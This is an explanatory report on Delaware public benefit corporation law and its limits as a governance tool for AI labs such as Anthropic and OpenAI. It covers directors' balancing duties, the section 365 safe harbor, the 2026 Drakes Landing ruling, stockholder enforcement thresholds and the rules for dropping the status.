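# Public benefit corporation status as a governance tool for AI labs, compared with OpenAI's capped-profit structure

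## Who a company's directors answer to

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public mission and the interests of the people the company affects alongside the financial interests of its stockholders. Two leading AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now PBCs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a certificate of incorporation, or charter, under which its public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains from it in the long run. OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT, has a certificate dated October 2025. The mission in its certificate is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The broadcaster CNA published both texts in September 2026, when Anthropic was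 preparing to sell shares to the public.

B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, lets companies that complete its assessment and pay a yearly fee call themselves B Corps. It later wanted something firmer than a certificate, so it lobbied state legislatures to create a new kind of company. Maryland created the first in 2010 and Delaware created its own version, the PBC, in 2013, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. PBC status is a legal form that changes what directors owe, and a PBC may or may not also hold B Lab's private certification. Delaware's version matters most because about two thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there, as are both labs.

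Founders of AI labs have argued that public benefit corporation status leaves directors free to put safety ahead of profit in a crisis. Two law professors, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), predicted in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that for OpenAI it would be "a fig leaf". Judging between these views requires knowing what the directors of an ordinary company may already do and who can stop them.

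### The board and the stockholders

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a corporation's board manages its business or directs the people who do, and it normally decides by majority vote at a meeting. Directors rarely run daily operations. Their work includes deciding long-term strategy and hiring and firing senior executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, a State of Delaware guide to the state's corporate law.

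Stockholders elect the directors. In *Roven v. Cotter*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, restated the default rule that directors serve one-year terms unless the company has a staggered board. A staggered board has two or three groups of directors, and only one group stands for election each year. If there are three groups of equal size, an unhappy majority of stockholders needs two annual elections to replace most of the board.

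Stockholders with a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director mid-term without giving a reason, though they usually need cause if the board is staggered. Directors cannot remove one another. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Court of Chancery confirmed this in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), where it also struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. So if a board dismisses a chief executive who is also a director, only the stockholders can remove that person from the board.

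Shareholders generally vote in proportion to the voting stock they hold, so one holder with most of it can usually elect the whole board. But the charter can give a particular class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This lets a company sell a large financial stake to investors while someone else chooses the board. Anthropic's trust, for example, gets its power from a special class of shares.

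### Loyalty, care and the business judgment rule

Directors control other people's property, and the law makes them fiduciaries, who must act with loyalty and care for those they serve. Lori Will, a judge on the Court of Chancery, summarized these duties as "Be faithful. Be informed" in *Back to Basics* (2026), a speech to a law journal's symposium.

The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for their own benefit, for instance by steering a contract to a firm they own. It also forbids them to break the law for profit. The duty of care concerns how directors decide, not how the decision turns out. They must look at the information that matters, read it critically and take advice where they need it. Courts intervene over a breach of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for disloyalty.

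In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Will says that employees, customers and the environment "can be a means, but not an end". Directors of an ordinary AI company may spend heavily on safety testing because an accident would ruin the company, but in principle they may not knowingly sacrifice stockholders' money purely for the good of strangers. Will defends this rule by arguing that accountability needs a single focus, because a board that can justify any decision by citing some group's interest is accountable to no one. Will was speaking about ordinary corporations, but the worry applies at least as much to a PBC, whose directors must serve several interests.

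In practice, the business judgment rule limits how far stockholders can enforce this principle. Courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, as long as most of them had no personal stake in it. If a board spends a billion dollars on a product that never reaches the market, stockholders who sue over the loss will normally fail. Disney's directors, for example, won on every count after a 37-day trial in a stockholder suit, even though the judge thought their conduct had fallen well short of good practice (Cadwalader, 2005). If most of the directors have a conflict of interest, they can lose this protection and must then generally show that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

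A careful board that delays an AI model on safety grounds, and records that a disaster would seriously harm the company, has little to fear from a lawsuit even if the company is not a PBC. McDonnell and Rozenshtein grant that safety-minded managers have significant leeway of this kind, but they think other legal and non-legal norms and practices still pull managers towards profit. One source of pressure is that shareholders, whose money is at stake, elect the board and can replace it.

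### When the company is for sale

Directors of an ordinary corporation lose much of this freedom when they sell control of it, because the Revlon rule then requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. For example, a board cannot accept the lower of two otherwise comparable cash offers to secure better treatment for the staff.

The rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). Pantry Pride, a supermarket company, bid $56.25 a share for the cosmetics maker Revlon, whose directors preferred a $57.25 offer from Forstmann Little, an investment firm. In return for Forstmann's offer, the board promised to deal with no one else. It also agreed that if another bidder acquired 40 percent of the shares, Forstmann could buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's bankers thought they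 were worth. The directors favored Forstmann partly because it would support the price of some notes Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue. The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It reasoned that the noteholders already had the rights their contract gave them, while the directors had become "auctioneers" who owed stockholders the best price.

The rule does not oblige a board to sell whenever a rich buyer makes an offer. The same court approved the defences that Revlon's directors had used earlier against bids they reasonably thought too low. The directors' duty changed only once the board had authorised talks with other buyers and the company's break-up had become inevitable. An ordinary AI lab's board can therefore reject a buyer it distrusts, provided it can give reasons connected to the company's long-term value. Once it has decided to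 sell control, however, it cannot accept a lower offer merely because the buyer seems safer.

In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that PBC directors' task in a sale is to balance several interests, not simply to get the best value for stockholders (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

### How a charity differs

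A charity has a board but no owners. Nobody can buy shares in it to vote the directors out, and the directors typically choose their own successors. A charity may earn more than it spends, but it cannot pay out the surplus as profit. For a charity to be tax-exempt, the IRS, the federal tax agency, requires that none of its earnings go to the benefit of a private shareholder or individual. The restriction also covers everything a charity owns. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, directors who tire of running a charity may dissolve it, but its assets must pass to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes.

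The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duty to the charity's purpose. When the nonprofit was considering a restructuring in 2024, its chair, Bret Taylor, described the board's fiduciary obligation as making sure that the company could keep advancing its mission (Axios, *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024). The chair of an ordinary company would have had to mention stockholders when describing the board's obligation.

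Because there are no stockholders who could sue, holding directors to the purpose is mainly a public official's job. The California Government Code's *Section 12598* (2024) makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year before announcing that she had no objection to a revised version, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But OpenAI is hardly a typical charity. California has some 135,000 registered charitable organisations, according to the state's guide, and no attorney general's office can review many of them that closely.

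The term "public benefit corporation" means different things in California and Delaware. In California it is a charity that may not distribute profits, and the for-profit counterpart is called a "benefit corporation". A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) may pay its stockholders as much as any other company.

### Why AI labs look for something else

OpenAI began as a charity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders expected tremendous benefits and serious risks from artificial general intelligence, and believed a public charity would serve their mission best. Because a charity cannot sell shares and donations did not cover the cost of research, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to take in investors. In December 2024, it wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted conventional equity at that scale.

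An ordinary corporation solves that problem but raises another. The labs warn that their products could hurt people who are neither customers nor owners. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list harms ranging from a chatbot defaming a third party to disinformation, mass surveillance and help with weapons of mass destruction. Economists call such costs externalities because the company that causes them does not bear them in full. A board that considers only stockholders' returns will therefore tend to take too much risk. Regulation is the usual remedy, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that it will be enough for AI, because regulators know less than the labs do and research can move abroad.

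That leaves hybrids, which take investors' money but are meant to keep investors from having final control. They have some precedent in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, where nonprofit foundations often own businesses. The studies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein review mostly find that these businesses do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk, but the evidence on their social record is more limited. It is unclear whether these findings would hold for a company that needs as much capital as an AI lab. Even a hybrid that works restrains only the lab that adopts it, not its competitors.

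### Four questions to ask of any structure

Lawyers can combine these parts in many ways. Readers can identify the combination a lab has chosen by answering four questions, but not from a phrase like "mission-driven company."

| Question | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the directors serve? | The corporation and its stockholders | The charitable purpose |
| Who appoints and removes the directors? | Stockholders, voting by shares | Usually the board itself |
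| Who can sue if directors breach their duty? | Stockholders | Chiefly the state attorney general |
| Who receives the money? | Stockholders | The charity, for its purpose only |

A company can change who receives its profits, who appoints its directors, or whom the directors must serve without changing the other two. A cap on investors' returns, such as OpenAI had from 2019 to 2025, redirects money but does not in itself change who sits on the board. A special class of shares can transfer the power to appoint directors without changing who receives the profits. PBC status mainly changes whom the directors must serve. It does not take away stockholders' power to elect directors or give the public a right to sue. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider it weak for this reason, since they think the most important part of governance is who holds power over decisions and who picks those people.

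## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines the form, and section 365 sets out directors' duties. A PBC follows the same law as every other Delaware corporation on any matter the subchapter doesn't cover.

### The stated benefit

Under section 362, a PBC exists to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its certificate must identify at least one specific benefit. Almost any benefit qualifies, because the section defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on any category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The section lists eleven kinds of effect, including artistic, religious and technological ones, and allows others. PBCs with publicly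 traded shares include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation stated its public benefit as developing advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 instead states the benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that Anthropic restated that purpose in its October 2026 filing for a share sale.

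OpenAI Group adopted the mission of its nonprofit parent, which OpenAI's *Our structure* states as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI on the terms of its restructuring, requires the two missions to be identical. The memorandum places the company's mission in Article III of the certificate, under the heading "Public Benefit".

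If either lab finished a model that would speed up drug research but could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, its directors could cite the same clause to argue for releasing the model because of the possible cures or holding it back because of the possible deaths. Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A director could also argue that the lab has to release the model to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that doing so benefits humanity in the long term. The word "responsibly" suggests caution but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. "Ensure" sets a demanding standard, yet OpenAI's directors must still decide for themselves whether a new chatbot feature has anything to do with artificial general intelligence.

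The certificate's wording could have been more exact. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged the company to use its certificate to define what it means for the technology to be safe and to benefit everyone. The OpenAI Charter is more detailed. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The certificate does not contain that promise. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, it would have to for the promise to be legally binding.

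### Three interests and no scale

Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit identified in its certificate of incorporation. The public's interests therefore count in their own right, not only as a means of making money for stockholders.

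The statute does not define "balance". It assigns no weights to the three interests, ranks none above the others and sets no minimum for any of them. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost stockholders $300 million and would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Section 365(a) provides no standard for deciding whether the delay is worthwhile. Two boards could reach opposite decisions and both truthfully report that they had balanced the three interests.

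The subchapter does not define the people "materially affected" either. For an AI lab, they could include users, employees, workers whose jobs the product replaces and victims of crimes committed with its help. Their interests conflict: a patient waiting for a new drug may want the model released at once, while someone at risk from a pathogen would prefer a delay. Having to weigh these interests gives directors more possible reasons for a decision, and so more freedom.

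The statute is also unclear on whether directors must strike a balance in each decision or only in managing the company as a whole, and no Delaware court has settled the question. Section 365(a) refers to managing "the business and affairs" of the company, which suggests the whole, but Section 365(b) refers to "a decision implicating the balance requirement", which suggests that single decisions matter too. If only the whole counts, a board could defend a string of profitable but risky launches by pointing to one costly act of restraint.

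The statute also sets no outside measure of success. The company must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but section 366 lets the board choose the objectives and standards. Experts told Boston 25 News that the mechanisms in Anthropic's filing give the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

OpenAI describes a PBC as a company that must "advance its stated mission and consider the broader interests of all stakeholders". This makes the duty to the mission sound stronger than it is under section 365(a), which requires directors to balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests. In a letter about an earlier version of OpenAI's plan, Not For Private Gain objected that PBC directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate creates one. OpenAI Group's certificate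 now creates one, but only for safety and security issues.

### No duty to the beneficiaries

Under the first part of Section 365(b), the public benefit provisions give a director no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. For example, nobody has a claim against Anthropic's directors merely because the company's stated benefit is for humanity. This limit covers only duties arising from the PBC provisions, so someone injured by an AI product may still have a claim under other law, such as negligence.

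Directors of a PBC owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders with a minimum stake may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, owe fiduciary duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries, as the California Attorney General's agreement records.

The rest of section 365(b) is a safe harbor for directors. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, a director "will be deemed to satisfy" the fiduciary duties owed to stockholders and the corporation if the decision is informed, disinterested and not "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because it is enough that one sensible person might have approved.

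The conditions concern how a director decides and whether a person of sound judgment could approve the result, and they do not require the director to strike the right balance. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, therefore describe the section as a statutory business judgment rule. The wording applies to each director's own decision, so one director's conflict of interest does not automatically remove the section's protection for the others.

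### Stock ownership and bad faith

Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. This matters because most directors of a start-up own some of its stock, which gives them a personal reason to favor stockholders' financial interests over the others they must balance. Under the rule, a chief executive with billions of dollars in a lab's stock can vote on whether to release a model and still count as disinterested. The same executive would have a conflict if a buyer of the company offered more for the executive's shares than for everyone else's.

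Section 365(c) also limits the consequences for directors who fail to meet the balancing requirement. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's certificate of incorporation shield directors from damages for carelessness, and section 145 governs when a company may cover directors' legal costs. Directors who act in bad faith can lose both protections. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for these purposes unless the certificate says it does.

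If a company's charter has the usual protective clause, directors without a conflict could neglect the mission without owing damages. A court might still order the company to take or stop an action, because section 102(b)(7) covers only damages.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, the 2013 law that created the form, directors had this protection against a claim of bad faith only if the company wrote it into its certificate. The legislature made the protection automatic in 2020 and also added the rule on stock ownership, which Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* explains. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) called the changes to directors' duties "clarifying". That word fits the rule on stock ownership, but the change on bad faith was larger, because companies that want strict treatment must now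 opt into it, whereas before 2020 companies had to opt into lenient treatment. An AI lab that wants to bind its directors more tightly can still do so by stating in its certificate that a failure to balance interests is bad faith.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

No Delaware court ruled on these duties for 13 years. The first judgment came on July 29, 2026, when Nathan Cook (2026) dismissed a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* MPower is a PBC that lends to international students, and its mission is to help them attend college in the United States. Because the case ended before trial, Cook took the facts from the stockholders' complaint.

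MPower had issued more than $600 million in loans and seemed to be nearing profitability in late 2024. But its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise the money by selling stock. On January 20, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors.

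One day before the deadline, the funds raised the offer to $20 million on the condition that they could convert their old debt into stock at $2.04 a share, later $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in the last financing round, in 2021. After conversion, the funds would own nearly 85 percent of the company, and the other stockholders' stake would fall from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

The board approved the terms on January 31 but kept the right to look for something better. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other investors had from March 6 to March 15 to study the company's records and make an offer. A group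 of existing stockholders offered $20 million, but Gordian turned them down.

MPower's lawyer and chief executive had recommended putting the deal to a stockholder vote. In March, investors with more than half of the stock wrote to the board to demand one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. Under the final terms, the funds lent about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

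The stockholders sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding the breach. Nobody disputed that the deal transferred control of the company, so the Revlon rule would have applied in an ordinary corporation.

### Why the Revlon rule did not apply

Cook distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what the law expects directors to do, from the standard of review, which is how strictly a court checks whether they did it. Delaware judges had often conflated the two. The difference is like that between a speed limit and how far drivers must exceed it before the police fine them.

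The Revlon rule requires directors to seek the best price and holds them to a stricter test than the business judgment rule. Under that test, called enhanced scrutiny, the court asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable end by reasonable means. Courts use it because a sale can tempt even honest directors to favor themselves or a preferred bidder. A court still may not replace the directors' reasonable choice with its own.

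When control of a PBC is sold, its directors do not have to concentrate on price, because such a rule would contradict section 365(a), which requires them to weigh other interests against price. Cook cited Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had written in 2014 that the PBC statute had this effect. The directors of an AI lab that is a PBC may therefore sell control to the bidder they consider the safer owner, even if another bidder offers more. They must weigh the difference in price against the other interests, and the ruling sets no figure for how large that difference can be.

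Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. This slightly overstates the law, since even an ordinary board need not accept every high offer. But only a PBC's board could refuse purely because it distrusted how the buyer would treat the public.

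Enhanced scrutiny, the stricter check, may still apply when control of a PBC is sold. Cook reasoned that the consequences of such a sale "do not vanish simply because a corporation is a public benefit corporation", and suggested the name "PBC" enhanced scrutiny for a version in which a court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not decide whether courts should apply this version, but said in a footnote that MPower's committee would almost certainly have passed. If a later court adopts it, a judge will for the first time have to decide whether a particular balance was reasonable, as well as whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts.

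### How the safe harbor ended the case

The stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee fell outside section 365(b), and they had already conceded that its members were disinterested.

Cook noted that the statute does not define "informed." Under the business judgment rule, the committee would be uninformed only if it was grossly negligent, which in corporate law means something close to recklessness. The stockholders admitted that they had no facts showing gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would need to show only that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. Cook did not choose between the two standards because the complaint failed under both. It alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns stockholders' money, one of the three interests. It did not address whether the committee had informed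 itself about the students or anyone else.

Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* reads the decision as requiring plaintiffs to show that directors were uninformed about all three interests, not just one. Under a literal version of that test, a board that studied its revenue forecasts but ignored safety would count as informed. Cook may have meant only that a complaint about price is not enough. A court would have to resolve this in a case about a neglected mission.

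On the last condition, Cook treated a decision that no sensible person would approve as waste, an old corporate law category for transactions in which the company receives practically nothing for what it gives. MPower had received cash it urgently needed, so the decision was not waste.

Late in the case, the stockholders argued that the committee had not balanced anything, because no record showed that it had. Cook rejected the argument because they had raised it too late and had no facts to support it. They had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. The directors therefore won without having to show that the committee had done any balancing. The court never found that the committee weighed the interests of international students, and the opinion does not discuss how the deal affected them.

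The funds also won, because section 365(b) treats protected directors as having met their duties, which left no breach for an investor to have assisted. An investor who presses a PBC's board for a deal therefore benefits from the board's safe harbor. Some other protections only spare directors from damages, so an outsider who helped with a breach can still be liable.

Law firms welcomed the ruling, though Wachtell Lipton (2026) warned that PBC status is "not a free pass". Dechert (2026), which represented Tilden Park, expects the ruling to give directors more certainty that courts will uphold their disinterested decisions, and noted that many prominent AI companies use the form. It is less certain how much PBC status contributed to the result. Cook wrote that the claim against the committee would almost certainly have failed anyway, under the clause in MPower's charter that shields directors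 from damages and under section 144, a separate safe harbor that Delaware widened in 2025. Section 144 also covers ordinary corporations, as Greco and Guarnera point out, so the same committee might well have won at a company that was not a PBC.

No appeal is publicly known, and Sidley's September 2026 account mentions none. A single trial judge decided the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court could rule differently in a later one.

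### A worked example: the board delays a model

A hypothetical lab has Anthropic's benefit clause and a board of seven. Two weeks before a launch, tests show that the new model gives untrained people much more help with making pathogens than the lab's policy allows. The safety team asks for three months to fix this. The finance team expects the delay to cost $300 million in revenue. One director is a partner in an investment fund with a large stake in a rival lab that would gain from the delay.

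Section 365(b) does not require the board to write anything down, and in court a stockholder would have to allege that the conditions were not met. But a well-advised stockholder will ask for the company's records and read the minutes before suing. Greco and Guarnera therefore advise boards to use the minutes and the directors' papers to record their consideration of each of the three interests.

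Good minutes would first record who was present, and then that the director with the stake in the rival disclosed it, left the room and did not vote. Owning stock in the lab would not be a reason for the chief executive to leave.

The minutes would then list what the directors read. The revenue forecast, the lab's remaining cash and the chance of losing customers to competitors would cover stockholders' financial interests. The test results would cover the people affected, along with the position of hospitals and other customers who had planned around the launch date. To weigh the public benefit, the directors would need an explanation of why a delay serves humanity in the long term, given that it would also hold up useful research. They would probably also want to see alternatives, such as launching on schedule with answers about biology blocked, and the safety team's opinion of whether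 that would work.

The minutes could end with the board's reason, stating that the delay will probably leave stockholders worse off and that the lower risk to the public justifies the loss. The directors of an ordinary corporation could not safely write that without adding that an accident would damage the company. The PBC's board does not have to put a number on any of the interests or explain how it weighed them.

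If the director with the stake in the rival stayed and voted for the delay, that director would lose the safe harbor's protection. If most of the board had such stakes, the decision could also fall outside the safe harbor, and a court could require the directors to show that it was entirely fair to the company.

The directors would also risk losing protection if they voted after a short call from the chief executive without asking for the test results or the forecast. A product delay does not transfer control of the company, so a court would probably apply the lenient standard of gross negligence. Directors who read the papers quickly but honestly would probably meet that standard.

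The cost of the delay would hardly matter. The decision would count as waste only if the company got essentially nothing in return for the lost revenue. That might happen if the board shelved a model indefinitely after tests had found no danger and could give no other reason. A 1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a disaster would count as something in return, even at a cost of $300 million.

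Directors who satisfy the safe harbor in Section 365(b) have met their duties. Those who fall outside it have not necessarily breached them, because a court would judge their conduct under the usual rules on care and loyalty. Directors who were careless but had no conflict would still owe no damages if the charter had the usual protective clause.

Suppose the same six directors read the same papers and vote the other way. They decide that the help to researchers and the $300 million outweigh the added risk, and they launch on schedule. Section 365(b) protects them equally, because they too are informed and disinterested, and it would be hard to prove that no sensible person would have agreed with them.

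## Who can enforce the public benefit, and how a company can drop it

If the hypothetical board had launched its model without reading the test results, it could have lost the safe harbor, but that would matter only if someone sued. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold a minimum stake on the day they file. The minimum is 2 percent of the outstanding shares in a private company, and the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares in a company listed on a national stock exchange.

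### What it costs to qualify

Going public greatly reduces the stake a stockholder in a large AI lab needs to enforce the public benefit. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, in May 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Two percent of that is $19.3 billion. If the company were listed at the same value, a stockholder would need $2 million of stock, or about 0.0002 percent. The $2 million threshold applies to every listed company worth more than $100 million; below that value, 2 percent is the smaller sum.

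Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A stockholder therefore needed about 24,100 shares at the offer price, or 17,900 at the opening price, to hold $2 million in stock.

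Before the listing, each of Anthropic's seven founders would probably have needed other shareholders to join a suit to meet section 367's 2 percent threshold. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held between 241 million and 246 million shares in September 2026. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, and 2 percent of that is roughly 360 million. The 18 billion includes employees' options and restricted stock, but section 367 counts only outstanding shares, so the actual threshold was somewhat lower.

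Stockholders may pool their shares to reach the threshold, and the shares need not carry votes. Employees with stock could therefore combine their holdings to sue a listed lab. A safety charity could also buy $2 million of shares, but it might have to do so before the lab makes the decision it wants to challenge. Section 367 keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf over a wrong done to it. One of those conditions, in section 327, is that the plaintiff must normally have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision.

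Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of its directors, probably could not bring such a suit. It holds a single special share, which is far below 2 percent and has no market price. The trust can instead replace directors who neglect the mission.

### Why nobody else can sue

Section 367 covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement. That wording excludes users, employees without stock and the general public. Under section 365(b), directors already owe these groups no duty based on their interest in the mission. Section 367 also excludes attorneys general, who would have to rely on another law or agreement, as California's and Delaware's do with OpenAI.

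The 2013 version mentioned only derivative suits, so a stockholder below the threshold might have argued that it could sue directly. In its summary of the 2020 amendments, the Delaware General Assembly described the new wording as clarifying that the threshold applies to any lawsuit over balancing.

The Delaware lawyers Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) describe one possible way around the threshold in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. If an ordinary company owns a PBC, a stockholder of the parent company might be able to sue the PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit. The stockholder would first have to ask the parent's board to act, or show that asking would be futile. But the lawyers think such suits may be largely impractical because of the test courts apply to them.

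An outsider cannot win a lawsuit by showing only that a board gave its stated mission too little weight, but can still sue over other wrongs. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

### What a winning stockholder gets

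According to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, a stockholder would have to allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. Otherwise, the stockholder would have to allege that the board pursued all three but made a trade-off no rational person would make. A lab that closed its safety team and never discussed the subject again might be vulnerable, but a lab that kept a small team and overruled it at every launch probably would not be.

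Unless the directors had a conflict of interest, the stockholder would have to seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) rather than damages. A judge could plausibly block a merger or tell the board to reconsider a decision with the missing information, but seems less likely to decide how much testing a model needs. The order would also have to come in time, because no court can retrieve every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once a lab has published them.

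Stockholders have little financial reason to bring such a case. They would have to pay for lawyers, and winning might reduce the company's earnings and the value of their shares. A stockholder who thinks a lab is too cautious has more reason to sue, and can use the same section because directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

### A report every two years

A stockholder who wants to sue first needs to know what the directors have done. One source is the statement that section 366 requires the company to issue at least every two years. The statement must cover both the public benefit and the interests of the people the company materially affects. It must include the board's objectives and standards, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

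The requirement for "objective factual information" rules out a purely promotional brochure, but the board decides which facts are relevant. Suppose a lab adopts the number of safety papers it publishes as its standard. It could truthfully report a rise from 40 papers to 60 and call the period a success by that standard, even if it had also cut the time it spent testing each model.

Section 366 does not require a company to use an outside standard, have its report audited or publish it. A company may add any of these requirements to its certificate or bylaws, as well as more frequent reports or periodic certification by a third party. A listed company's report is public in practice because it goes to every stockholder, but a private lab's report may reach only investors and employees with stock.

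A lab could develop, release and replace several models in the two years between reports, so the statement is more useful for judging a board's general record than for catching a dangerous launch. The section specifies no penalty for a late or missing statement. But the 2 percent threshold applies only to suits over balancing, so a smaller stockholder could arguably ask a court to order the company to produce one.

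### The stricter model statute

Many other states based their laws on a model statute that B Lab promoted, and these laws usually call the company a benefit corporation. The model differs from Delaware's law on several points, though states have changed some of its details.

| | Delaware PBC | Model statute |
|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | At least one specific benefit that the company chooses | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole |
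| Report | At least every two years | Every year |
| Measure of success | Standards the board adopts | A standard set by an independent third party |
| Publication | Only if the certificate or bylaws require it | Required |
| Who can sue over the mission | Stockholders above the threshold | The company, a director, stockholders with 2 percent, and anyone else the charter names |
| Stockholder vote to leave | A majority of the voting power | Two thirds of each class |

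The independent standard matters most for AI labs because a board that must use someone else's measure cannot simply choose the one that makes it look best. But general business standards were not designed to judge whether an AI model is safe to release, so a lab might score well for its treatment of staff and its energy use while taking large risks with its products. The model statute also does not require an audit of the report.

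A single director's right to sue could also help, because a safety-minded director outvoted by the rest of the board would not need to find investors with 2 percent of the stock. The public still cannot sue unless the company grants that right, and the model legislation rules out damages for failing to produce the benefit.

### How leaving became easier

The law also has to determine how easily a company can abandon its mission once keeping it becomes expensive. When the Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in 2013, it made the form hard to adopt and fairly hard to drop. It has since relaxed these requirements twice.

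| Rules from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90 percent of each class, including non-voting stock | Two thirds of each class, including non-voting stock |
| 2015 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock |
| 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |

Suppose a company has 60 voting shares with one vote each and 40 non-voting shares. In 2013, its managers needed approval from the holders of 40 voting shares and 27 non-voting shares to drop its public benefit status, so investors with 14 non-voting shares could stop them. From 2015 they needed only the 40 voting shares, and since 2020 they have needed 31.

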